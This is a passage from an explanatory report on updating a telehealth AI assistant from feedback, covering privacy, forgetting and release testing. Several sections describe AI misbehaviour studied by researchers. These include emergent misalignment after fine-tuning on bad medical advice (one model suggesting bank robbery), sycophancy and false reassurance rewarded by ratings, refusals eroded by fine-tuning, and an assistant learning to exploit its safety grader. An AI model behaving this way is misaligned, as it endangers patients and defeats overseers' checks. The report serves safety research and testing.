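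Clinicians disagree, so it matters where the company uses second opinions. In an experiment at Meta, three people judged each pair of chatbot replies. Reward models trained on a single opinion per pair did about as well as those trained only on unanimous pairs. But the choice of test data affected whether improvement was visible. With training, one type of reward model improved from 67% to 71% accuracy when tested against unanimous pairs, but seemed to make almost no progress when tested against single opinions, staying at 59% to 60%. Multiple opinions are therefore most useful in the test set. However, the Meta team was measuring how engaging replies were, and cautions that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in training too.

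### Clinicians' overrides

Clinicians give feedback whenever they *override*, or decline, a system's recommendation. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. They propose treating each override as a training pair in which the clinician's choice is ranked above the system's.

Overrides are hard to interpret because clinicians override recommendations for different reasons. They may know something missing from the record, disagree with the recommendation, lack time, have to follow a local protocol, or not feel able to carry out the treatment. Only disagreement is direct evidence that the recommendation was wrong. Acceptance can also be weak evidence that a recommendation was right, if the clinician accepts nearly everything.

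Singh and colleagues worry most about lack of confidence. In their example, a system correctly recommends a heart-failure drug, but 35 of 50 clinicians refer the patient to a cardiologist because they have never started the drug themselves. A model trained on these overrides would stop recommending it. The proposed remedy gives each clinician a weight of

β₀ + β₁κ,

where κ is an estimate of the clinician's skill in that area, from 0 to 1.

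Whether this works depends on the weights. Suppose the 35 who override have a κ of 0.2 and the 15 who accept have a κ of 0.9. In a rough tally of weighted votes, with β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, acceptance wins 13.7 to 9.8. With β₀ and β₁ both at 0.5, the overrides win 21 to 14.3, and the system drops a good recommendation despite the weighting.

The method also estimates a clinician's skill partly from how well the reward model predicts their choices. An expert who rightly disagrees with a mistaken model could therefore look unskilled. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the model against patients' outcomes. They also point out that once a system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can't accept it, so the system gets no evidence that it was wrong to stop. They work for a company that is developing the approach and have not yet published results.

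Other clinician feedback also has weaknesses. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), which evaluates AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, found that individual clinicians' preferences vary significantly, so an edit may reflect one doctor's style. Clinicians and patients can also disagree about the same visit. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) compared visits with and without access to a chatbot. With the chatbot, patients reported worse communication and lower satisfaction, while physicians found patients better prepared and clearer. Only some patients answered the survey, and neither the patients' nor the physicians' reports show whether the care was better.

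### Reports on AI scribes

Feedback on AI scribes, which write notes from recorded visits, shows how little most clinicians report. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied 50,123 visits in a large US hospital system. Doctors left written comments on 467 of them, or 0.93%, and 415 of the 470 doctors never left any. Of the 390 comments related to safety, 72 concerned medication errors, such as wrong names or doses, and another 37 concerned confusion about who had said what or who was present.

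That is about 1.4 reported medication errors per 1,000 visits. If doctors reported one error in 20, the true rate would be about 29 per 1,000, and nothing in the comments could rule that out. Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor may correct a note without reporting the problem. A developer who treats notes without comments as good examples would train on the unreported errors. Comparing each draft with the note that the doctor finally signed would reveal many of the unreported corrections, but not the errors that the doctor missed.

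The comments also overrepresent some specialties. Sleep medicine accounted for 67 of the 390, apparently because one specialist wrote often. Her comments are reason enough to fix the faults she found, but they don't show that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at other specialties.

### Measuring what patients understood

Another option is to reward an assistant for how well patients understand what it explains. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) built NoteAid-Chatbot, which explains hospital discharge notes. They first fine-tuned a small language model on invented conversations. The model then discussed invented notes with a simulated patient who could not see them. Afterwards, the patient took a multiple-choice test, and the score determined the model's reward.

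Fine-tuning lowered the reading level of the chatbot's messages from about US grade 11 to grade 7.6, and the reward lowered it further, to 7.2. In a small trial with 13 students playing patients, those taught by the chatbot scored 0.72 on the test, compared with 0.65 for those taught by non-experts and 0.75 for those taught by an expert. Each group had only four or five students, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

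Flattery is less likely to raise a comprehension score than a star rating, because the patient has to give the right answers. But a patient can understand advice that is wrong, and a chatbot can learn to teach only what the test covers. For the telehealth assistant, a useful question would be which symptoms should make the patient seek help. The 62-year-old man would have answered it incorrectly, because the assistant never told him. Clinicians would have to write the correct answers, and patients may not want to take a test when they are ill.

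### Later health outcomes

Health outcomes are closest to what everyone wants, but one patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether a reply was good. Suppose 5 in 1,000 patients are admitted to hospital within a week after good advice to rest, and 15 in 1,000 after bad advice. Then 98.5% of the bad replies would look successful. Developers can still use outcomes to compare versions of the assistant across many patients, or to pick conversations for clinicians to review.

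An admission isn't always a failure, either. If the assistant sends a man with pneumonia to hospital, his admission shows that the assistant did its job. Singh and colleagues warn that a patient might have had the same outcome whatever the clinician did, and that records often miss care given elsewhere. They recommend statistical corrections like those for masking by treatment, which have the same limits here.

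### What a trained model can leak

Training a language model on patients' conversations creates a privacy risk that reviewing them does not, because the model can memorise the text and repeat it to someone else. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to diagnose disease. The models became better at diagnosis but also reproduced 3,192 items of legally protected information, such as identifying details.

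Removing those details would not have been enough. In a manual review of 200 outputs, the researchers found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive information, including diagnoses, treatments and family relationships. Larger models memorised more. Later training may not erase memorised data, since in another experiment up to 87% of it survived from an earlier stage after fine-tuning on new tasks.

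### What differential privacy costs

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. For any possible result of training,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, including a record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. With ε = 7, the limit is about 1,100 times, which is weak. To achieve this, the training program limits the size of each example's effect on the parameters and adds random noise.

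Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, applied the method to every stage of training a medical chatbot, including the reward model. The training pairs contained no patient ratings. Real doctors' replies served as the better option and replies from a model told to act as a non-expert as the worse one. Bhujel then tested the chatbot on 500 biomedical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe:

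| Model | Accuracy | Correct when the answer is yes | Correct when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuned, no privacy | 64.2% | 83.3% | 52.6% |
| Fine-tuned and trained with a reward model, no privacy | 63.6% | 82.6% | 52.0% |
| PrivMedChat, ε = 7 | 54.6% | 95.3% | 4.6% |
| PrivMedChat, ε = 1 | 55.2% | 97.1% | 4.6% |

On this test, adding privacy protection eliminated the entire benefit of training. The private models nearly always answered yes, as the original model did. Since ε = 1 performed no worse than ε = 7, there was little reason to accept the weaker protection of ε = 7.

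Bhujel is more optimistic, because the private chatbot's replies resembled doctors' replies about as closely as the non-private models' replies did. A jury of language models also gave the private chatbot a higher overall score (2.86) than the non-private fine-tuned model (2.40). But the jury did not assess the non-private model trained with a reward model, so the higher score may be due to the reward model rather than privacy.

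None of the models leaked detectably, so the experiment did not show that differential privacy prevents leaks. Attempts to guess whether a conversation was in the training data did little better than chance even without differential privacy, and no model reproduced any of the 25 planted strings. Bhujel used conversations with identifying details already removed and trained only a small set of added parameters, which may explain the contrast with the Yale records. Developers should therefore test their own models for leaks. The formal guarantee of differential privacy is still valuable because it also covers attacks not yet invented.

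The guarantee applies to each training example separately. If a patient contributes ten conversations, the limit for all ten together is ten times the original ε, so a cap on contributions protects her privacy as well as limiting her influence. The telehealth company can also avoid training on patients' own words. A clinician could rewrite the 62-year-old man's conversation with a different age, family and phrasing but keep the returning fever and the breathlessness. This takes clinicians' time, and the rewritten version may lose the casual way he mentioned the stairs. The assistant needs to learn to notice symptoms mentioned that casually.

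## Fine-tuning without losing other behaviour

Even a carefully corrected set of ratings covers only part of what the telehealth assistant does. If nearly all the rated conversations are about coughs and colds, the ratings contain little evidence about how it should respond to chest pain, suicidal thoughts or a question about a lethal dose, but training on them can still change its replies to all three.

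### Why training changes things nobody rated

A language model has no separate parameters for coughs. Most parameters contribute to most replies, so an adjustment that pleases patients with colds also affects everyone else. As a much simplified illustration, suppose the chance that the assistant sends a patient to an emergency department is

1 / (1 + exp(*w* − *s*)),

where *s* measures how serious her symptoms sound and *w* is the assistant's general tendency to reassure. With *s* = 3 for chest pain and *w* = 0, the chance is 95%. Patients with colds like reassurance, so training on their ratings raises *w* to 1. The chance for chest pain then falls to 88%. That means about 72 fewer referrals per 1,000 such patients, although none of them rated anything.

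Enough training conversations about chest pain would correct this, but ratings come from a narrow range of situations. Han and colleagues at Meta found that users left hearts on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

When patients do rate a safeguard, they often rate it poorly, because they dislike refusals and bad news. Meta's team trained a reward model on heart reactions and relied on a separate safety reward to offset that model's bias against justified refusals. Without a similar safety reward, training on ratings would make justified refusals rarer.

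### Forgetting, weaker safeguards and changes of character

*Forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities or safeguards when a model is trained on something new. A medical assistant model might become worse at calculating a child's dose, which an exam-style test would probably reveal. Or it might keep all its medical knowledge but stop refusing to help someone use a false story to get opioids. Exam scores would not show that change, so developers have to test safeguards separately.

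A change of character is broader than either of these. A model trained on careless medical advice may apply what it learned far too widely and start giving harmful advice about money or cars, topics absent from the training data.

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

By 2023, researchers knew that a malicious user could remove a model's safeguards by training it on harmful examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that harmless, commonly used training data can also weaken safeguards, though to a lesser extent. Other teams have since found the same effect in several families of open-weight models.

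*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than thirty methods now exist for preventing or repairing this damage. Which works best is hard to tell because researchers typically test each method on their own damaged model and score it with their own judge. Many of the methods assume that refusals depend on a small part of the parameter space, which ordinary training overwrites and a repair can restore. Other research suggests that safety and ability are harder to separate than these methods assume.

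Seth and colleagues' software measures a model's average refusal rate on seven sets of mostly harmful requests. It separately counts refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming. A medical developer needs both numbers, because an assistant that refused every question about overdoses would do well on the first measure but would not help a parent whose toddler has just swallowed tablets.

Medical fine-tuning has no consistent effect on safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall benefit from it. Three medical models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) became less safe, UltraMedical became consistently safer, and the effect on MedGemma depended on the model's size. So medical training doesn't have to weaken safeguards, but a hospital can't assume that a medical model is safer than a general one.

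### Emergent misalignment from bad medical advice

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a model on bad health advice can also make it give harmful answers on other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 prompts, most of them not about health. The models trained on either set of wrong answers promoted harmful or illegal acts, while the model trained on correct answers did not. Another model, trained on bad car-maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when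 asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to filter out.

The team also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, using a program that scored its answers and rewarded wrong ones. Broad misalignment appeared in many of these experiments too. The reward was only a number and contained no text to imitate, so copying the style of bad answers is not the whole explanation.

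Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, using a method that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. A model probably learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning it to give bad health advice probably makes a reckless character more prominent, because that is an easy way to produce such advice, and the character's other behaviour then appears too.

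When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, 25% wrong answers was enough to cause mild misalignment. In the earlier telehealth example, the audit found unsafe replies in about 2% of five-star conversations. One round of training on ratings of a reasonably safe assistant is therefore unlikely to change its character broadly. But Wang and colleagues warn that 25% is not a lower limit, and the internal feature was already more active at 5%. Repeated training on popular but unsafe replies could also raise their share.

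Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and on reckless medical advice. The code consistently caused misalignment in only two models, but the medical advice did so in all 12. The medical result overstates how broad the change was, because many of the test prompts concerned harm and human safety, and a model that had learned only to be reckless with patients would also do badly on those. Seven of the 12 models trained on the medical advice got worse on a separate test of common misconceptions.

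When models were trained on insecure code, stopping early avoided misalignment in five of seven cases while the model kept at least 90% of what it had learned. This never worked for bad medical advice, because the misalignment appeared too early. So a developer who accidentally trains on bad medical advice can't rely on a short training run for protection. Starting from a better-behaved model doesn't help much either. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose original training had made them less prone to misbehave were still susceptible to misalignment when trained on bad medical advice and similar data.

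The damage is easier to reverse than to prevent. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using a similar number of correct health answers instead reduced the score to 0.5%. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove. A developer must also first notice that something is wrong.

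### Whether warmer models make more mistakes

Patients appreciate kindness, so training on their ratings will probably make the assistant warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth reduces accuracy. They had GPT-4o make the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations warmer without changing their content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations.

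The warm models made more errors on all four sets of test questions, including 8.6 percentage points more on medical exam questions. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it was 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. One test question was whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026), most models' answers describe this as a hoax, but a warm model's answer might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

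Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and only the smallest did worse on a broad multiple-choice exam. To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the problem, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'.

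Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the missing comparison is a model trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. They ran it with three small models and 15,870 conversations from the same source. On medical exam questions, the results were:

| Model | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
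|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 58% | 59% |

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the damage came from training on general chat, whatever its tone. But they scored multiple-choice answers, while Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the models' responses to questions sent as chat messages. This difference may matter, although Ibrahim and colleagues say it is still unclear which features of a task bring out the extra errors. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test also couldn't have shown much added harm, since the original models already agreed with the user more than 93% of the time. Their results show that fine-tuning can do a lot of damage without any warmth, but they don't rule out that warmth adds to it, especially with distressed users.

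They also tried a smaller set of 4,803 examples chosen to match the test subjects. The tone of the replies was direct for mathematics, firm against false claims, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Training on these examples mostly did less harm than training on the general chat, but the results were uneven. Llama's share of safe replies to harmful requests rose from 81% to 89%, while its medical exam score fell from 59% to 55%.

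For the telehealth assistant, the riskiest case is a frightened patient who is sure her breathlessness is only anxiety. A developer who makes the assistant warmer should test it on such patients and compare it with a version trained on the same conversations in their original tone.

### Charging the model for moving away

The usual way to limit side effects is to subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. Training then looks for the model π that maximises

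E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

- *x* is a conversation and *y* is a reply that the model π generates.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward, such as the predicted number of stars, and E is its average over many conversations and replies.
- π₀ is the *reference model*, usually the version from before this round of training.
- KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) over the new model's replies. It is zero if the two models give every reply the same probability.
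- β is the price of moving away. A high β means gentle training. It is the inverse of the training pressure in Shapira and colleagues' analysis, which used the same symbol.

Suppose the assistant can give one of two replies to a patient with worrying symptoms. One sends her for an examination and would get four stars. The other falsely reassures her and would get five. The reference model gives the second reply 10% of the time. The last two columns of the table show the value of the whole objective for two choices of β.

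| Share of reassuring replies | Average stars | KL | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.10 | 0 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| 23% | 4.23 | 0.07 | **4.16** | 4.21 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 0.51 | 3.99 | 4.37 |
| 86% | 4.86 | 1.59 | 3.27 | **4.46** |
| 100% | 5.00 | 2.30 | 2.70 | 4.42 |

Training raises the share from 10% to 23% with β = 1, and to 86% with β = 0.25. The penalty only slows the move towards whatever the reward favours, and it would slow a good change just as much. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports both effects from adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty was good at preventing emergent misalignment, including from bad medical advice, but it also kept models from properly learning a harmless arithmetic task that differed from what they already did.

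Average KL can also stay small when the assistant's behaviour changes a lot in a few conversations. If 1 patient in 1,000 has worrying symptoms and the assistant switches to reassuring all of them, the KL over all conversations is only 0.0023. The program measures KL only on conversations in the training set, so if no patient there has chest pain, the penalty does not directly limit changes in how the assistant responds to it.

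### Which training methods forget less

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example answers supplied by someone else. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and is trained to produce more of the good ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much the two methods make a model forget. They trained a small language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When both methods reached the same skill at the new task, reinforcement learning had left the old abilities nearly intact, even without a KL penalty, while supervised fine-tuning had damaged them considerably.

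A toy experiment suggests why. A small network was trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even number counted as a correct answer for an even digit. Supervised training forced one arbitrary choice among the correct answers. Reinforcement learning strengthened whichever correct answers the network already tended to give, so it changed the network less. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the parameters had moved. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

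When the researchers chose supervised labels as close as possible to the original network's answers, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the algorithm alone did not determine how much it forgot.

In the paper's subtitle, *Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less*, "online" means that the model learns from its own fresh samples, not that a deployed system learns from its users. The telehealth company could do all of this training with simulated patients as part of a periodic update.

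The result also suggests that the company could have the assistant draft several replies and ask a clinician to choose the best one or edit it lightly. A reply that a clinician writes from scratch may be very unlike anything the assistant would produce, so training on it could cause more forgetting. Using drafts works only if at least one is nearly right. If the assistant never tells the 62-year-old man with the returning fever to get examined that day, someone has to write that reply.

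A model that forgets less can still learn harmful behaviour from a bad reward. In this study, the model was rewarded for correct answers, but a patient may reward false reassurance. The chatbot in the simulated therapy experiment also learned from its own replies, and it still became harmful to vulnerable users.

### Mixing in other data

Another remedy for forgetting is to train on examples of the behaviour that should stay the same. This also helps risk-prediction models. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained a model that predicts weeks with dangerously high blood sugar, using data from 496 young people with diabetes. Retraining on only the latest batch gave less stable predictions and larger differences between groups of patients than retraining on all past data. Retraining on a random sample of past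 data, no larger than one batch, gave about the same accuracy as retraining on the full set. Old records are therefore worth keeping even if the developer can't train on all of them.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six language models, each trained on a mix of half ordinary chat and half bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Five showed negligible emergent misalignment, but the sixth, trained on the financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time.

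The choice of examples matters as well as the amount. Kaczér and colleagues found that adding random harmless examples only partly prevented emergent misalignment and made some replies incoherent. They got better results by choosing examples that an aligned model finds much easier to predict than misaligned models do. The score for each example was

(*L*₁ − *L*₀) / (*L*₀ + ε),

where *L*₁ is the average prediction error of several misaligned models, *L*₀ is the error of the aligned one, and ε is a small number that stops very low values of *L*₀ from dominating. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and too many of these made the model answer ordinary questions incoherently, so the team removed them. The remaining examples gave the best overall results of the methods tested.

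Ratings tend to discourage refusals, emergency referrals and well-explained bad news, so a medical developer would have to mix some examples of these back into the training data. But in the therapy simulation, mixing in even large amounts of safety data hardly reduced the harm to vulnerable users. General examples seem to work better against a broad change in the model's character than against a narrow behaviour that the reward keeps reinforcing.

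### Small adapters that can be removed

Developers often leave the original parameters alone and train a small add-on, or *adapter*. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a large table of parameters *W* with

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables and training changes only these. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, *B* and *A* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

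The main advantage of an adapter is that the company can switch it off and get the old model back exactly if the new assistant turns out to be too reassuring. The training program can also calculate the KL penalty by running the model once with the adapter and once without, so it doesn't need a second full copy of the model in memory.

An adapter makes a bad update easy to undo, but it doesn't make one less likely. Even a small adapter can change behaviour a great deal. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that researchers have produced emergent misalignment with adapters of width 1, the smallest possible. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to how much a model forgets.

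### A floor on safety

None of these methods tells the training program that some losses are unacceptable. A *constrained objective* does. It maximises the average rating on the condition that safety stays above a fixed floor:

maximise average stars, subject to *S* ≥ *s*₀,

where *S* is the share of replies that clinicians judge safe and *s*₀ is the lowest share the company will accept. A weighted sum instead maximises stars + λ × *S*, where λ is the number of stars that one percentage point of safety is worth.

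Suppose training produces three candidate versions:

| Version | Average stars | Replies judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 99% |
| B | 4.4 | 98% |
| C | 4.9 | 96% |

With a floor of 98%, the company gets version B, which a weighted sum would never give. A has the highest total if λ is above about 0.23, and C does if λ is below it. A small change in λ around this value can therefore move the company from the safest version to the least safe one.

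A weight that works today can also fail at the next update. With λ = 0.3, the company gets version A. Then a new round of training finds version D, which has 5.0 stars and 97% safe replies. D gains 0.8 stars over A and loses two percentage points of safety. The weighted sum counts that loss as only 0.6 stars, so D scores higher than A. At 10,000 conversations a day with one reply each, D would give 200 more unsafe replies a day. The floor rejects D regardless of its star rating. Under a weighted sum, a less safe version scores higher whenever its gain in stars is greater than λ times its loss of safety.

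The two approaches are more similar during training than they may appear, because a program can enforce a floor by raising λ whenever measured safety is too low and lowering it when safety is well above the floor. The right value of λ depends on how many stars the assistant can gain by being less safe, and each update may change that. A fixed weight would work as well if someone knew the right value in advance and it never changed.

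If 2% of patients are breathless, the assistant could give all of them unsafe advice and still meet a requirement that 98% of patients get safe advice. The company therefore needs separate minimums for breathlessness, chest pain and other dangerous symptoms. Clinicians can't grade every reply during training, so a safety model has to do it, and the assistant may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Clinicians should therefore grade fresh replies from the finished version, and if it misses any of the minimums, the company should keep using the previous version.

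## Testing an update before and after release

Suppose the telehealth company has fine-tuned a new version of its assistant on corrected ratings, and the scores from training look good. The assistant may have learned to exploit the models that gave those scores, so the company needs separate evidence before it replaces the version patients use now. A full release could have five steps:

1. The old and new versions both answer a fixed set of test cases that the company never uses for training.
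2. Clinicians grade a sample of replies without knowing which version wrote them.
3. The new version runs in shadow deployment for a week or two.
4. A small share of patients get the new version, under stopping rules written in advance.
5. Everyone gets it, while the company keeps the old version ready and continues to monitor.

If the new version fails at any step, patients keep the old one.

### What the test set contains

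Each test case is a patient conversation for which clinicians have agreed on the right action before seeing any reply. The set should concentrate on behaviours that training on ratings may erode. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update before release, for example, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. The telehealth company needs at least three kinds of case:

- **Emergencies.** Patients describe chest pain, suicidal thoughts or new breathlessness, and some of them play it down.
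- **Unneeded antibiotics.** Patients with viral infections press for antibiotics over several messages, because models often give way only after the first reply.
- **Uncertainty.** The right reply is that nobody can tell without examining the patient.

Each kind needs its opposite as well, such as colds that only need rest. Otherwise an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would pass.

The team must not use these cases to choose between candidate versions, because the winner's score will partly reflect luck on those cases. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured this effect in prediction models. A simple rule accepted any update that scored better than the current model on data that had helped select it. On 12 tasks built from past clinical data, 20% of the accepted updates were false improvements, meaning they were no better than the current model on fresh data. A stricter rule selected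 the update on one part of the data, judged it on the rest, and required a gain clearly above a minimum. It accepted no false improvements on those tasks. Across all the collections tested, 38% to 64% of accepted updates with an apparent gain of half a percentage point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those with a gain above two points.

The same problem builds up when a team reuses a test set for years, so the company should hold back some cases until the final test and regularly add new ones.

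### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the old version responds correctly to 95% of emergencies, and the company will tolerate a fall of at most one percentage point. That point is the non-inferiority margin, *m*. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the expected success rates of the old and new versions, the number of cases each version needs is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀ + *m*)².

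*Practical approaches to Bayesian sample size determination in non-inferiority trials* gives this standard formula in a slightly different form. With *z*₁ set to 1.645, a version that has lost exactly one point has only a 5% chance of passing. With *z*₂ set to 0.842, a version as good as the old one has an 80% chance of passing. If both versions' rates are 95%, *n* is about 5,900 cases per version.

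A one-point margin is strict by the standards of medical research. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of eight points among trials that compared proportions. Using that margin here would require only 92 cases per version. But if 100 of the assistant's 10,000 daily conversations are emergencies, each point lost means one more missed emergency a day, so an eight-point margin would allow nearly 3,000 more missed emergencies a year.

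Releasing an update unless a test finds a statistically significant loss favours small tests, because a loss is harder to detect with less data. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a model's score falls by 20 points, the tolerance is five points and the standard error is ten. The model would be released 56% of the time under this rule, but less than 0.1% of the time under a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the loss is within the tolerance.

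The company can use the rule of three to estimate how common a rare, serious failure could be. If no failures occur in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this rule for drug side effects. If an update handles 300 cases of suicidal thoughts without a failure, its failure rate could still be 1%.

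An audit of a small sample can find no unsafe outputs even if the system produces some every day. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced a language model that comments on clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from the first version, could assess 99, and found no unsafe output. By the rule of three, which gives an approximate 95% upper limit, up to 3% could still have been unsafe. Clinicians used that version in about 60% of Penda's more than 1,000 daily visits, so the audit could not rule out about 18 unsafe outputs a day.

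### Paired tests and enriched case sets

The company needs far fewer cases if both versions answer the same ones. A case that both versions get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference between them. If the versions are equally good overall and *d* is the share of cases that exactly one of them gets right, the number needed is roughly

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *d* / *m*².

With *d* at 3%, this gives about 1,850 cases instead of 5,900. The reduction depends on how much the versions' errors overlap. If their errors were unrelated, *d* would be 9.5% and the formula would again give 5,900.

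Sampling conversations at random is an inefficient way to find emergencies. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives the example of estimating the share of fractures that an automated method detects. If that share is expected to be 90% and the margin of error is five points, the study needs 692 patients when 20% have a fracture, and only the 138 or so with fractures contribute to the estimate. If 1% of telehealth conversations are emergencies, finding 1,850 of them would take 185,000 random conversations.

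An *enriched* test set contains a much higher share of emergencies than ordinary use does. The company can collect these cases from old conversations or have clinicians write them. It has to reweight the overall results to estimate performance on an average day. Cases written by clinicians may be too easy, because a clinician will probably make the important symptom more prominent than a real patient would.

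### Small losses over many updates

Even a good test allows small losses, and they can add up. If ten updates in a row each lose the one percentage point the margin allows, correct escalation falls from 95% to 85%, even though each version passed when compared with the one before. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

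Ten full-point losses in a row would be very unlikely, because each has only a 5% chance of passing. But with 1,850 paired cases and *d* at 3%, a version that has lost half a point passes about a third of the time. A company that proposed 30 such versions would release about ten and lose about five points. If the company also had to show that each version was within one point of the original, a second half-point loss would bring the total to one point and have only a 5% chance of passing.

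In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several approval rules with a margin of five points. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, so the proposals gradually got worse. In another, the proposals improved at first, then alternately declined and improved. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved model, which was within half a point of its specificity.

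| Approval rule | Proposals get worse | Proposals rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the last version let performance decline gradually over successive updates, while comparing only with the original let later improvements be lost. Comparing with every approved version avoided both problems. The telehealth company could get most of this benefit by comparing each candidate with the original, the current version and the best version so far. The candidate will probably differ more from the original than from the current version, so comparing it with the original needs more cases.

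These results assume that patients stay the same over time. When changing conditions kept altering which model was better, sensitivity under the strictest rule ended at about 63%, compared with 77% for the original model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also notes that the guarantees against creep fail when the data shift. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

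### Results by patient group

An average can hide a loss among older patients or those who write in a second language, so each important group needs its own test. The shortcut of checking only for significant harm works less well as groups are added, because the usual correction for multiple tests makes each one less sensitive. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, an update lost 2.2 points in one of 32 groups, where the limit was two. With that correction, the update passed the shortcut test in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%. The loss was only just over the limit, so these results don't show that the shortcut would miss large losses as often.

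Requiring every group to pass has the opposite weakness, because it can reject a good update. If an update is as good as the current version in all eight groups and has an 80% chance of passing in each, it has only a 17% chance of passing in all of them, assuming the results are independent. Raising the overall chance to 80% takes about 3,800 paired cases per group with a one-point margin and *d* at 3%, or about 420 with a three-point margin. The company could reasonably keep the one-point margin for all patients together and use the three-point margin for each group, except where a small loss would be especially dangerous.

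When Zhang and colleagues tried their method on images of handwritten digits, it kept the old model in every run, even where the new model was more accurate on average, because the tests had too few cases.

### Changes for individual patients

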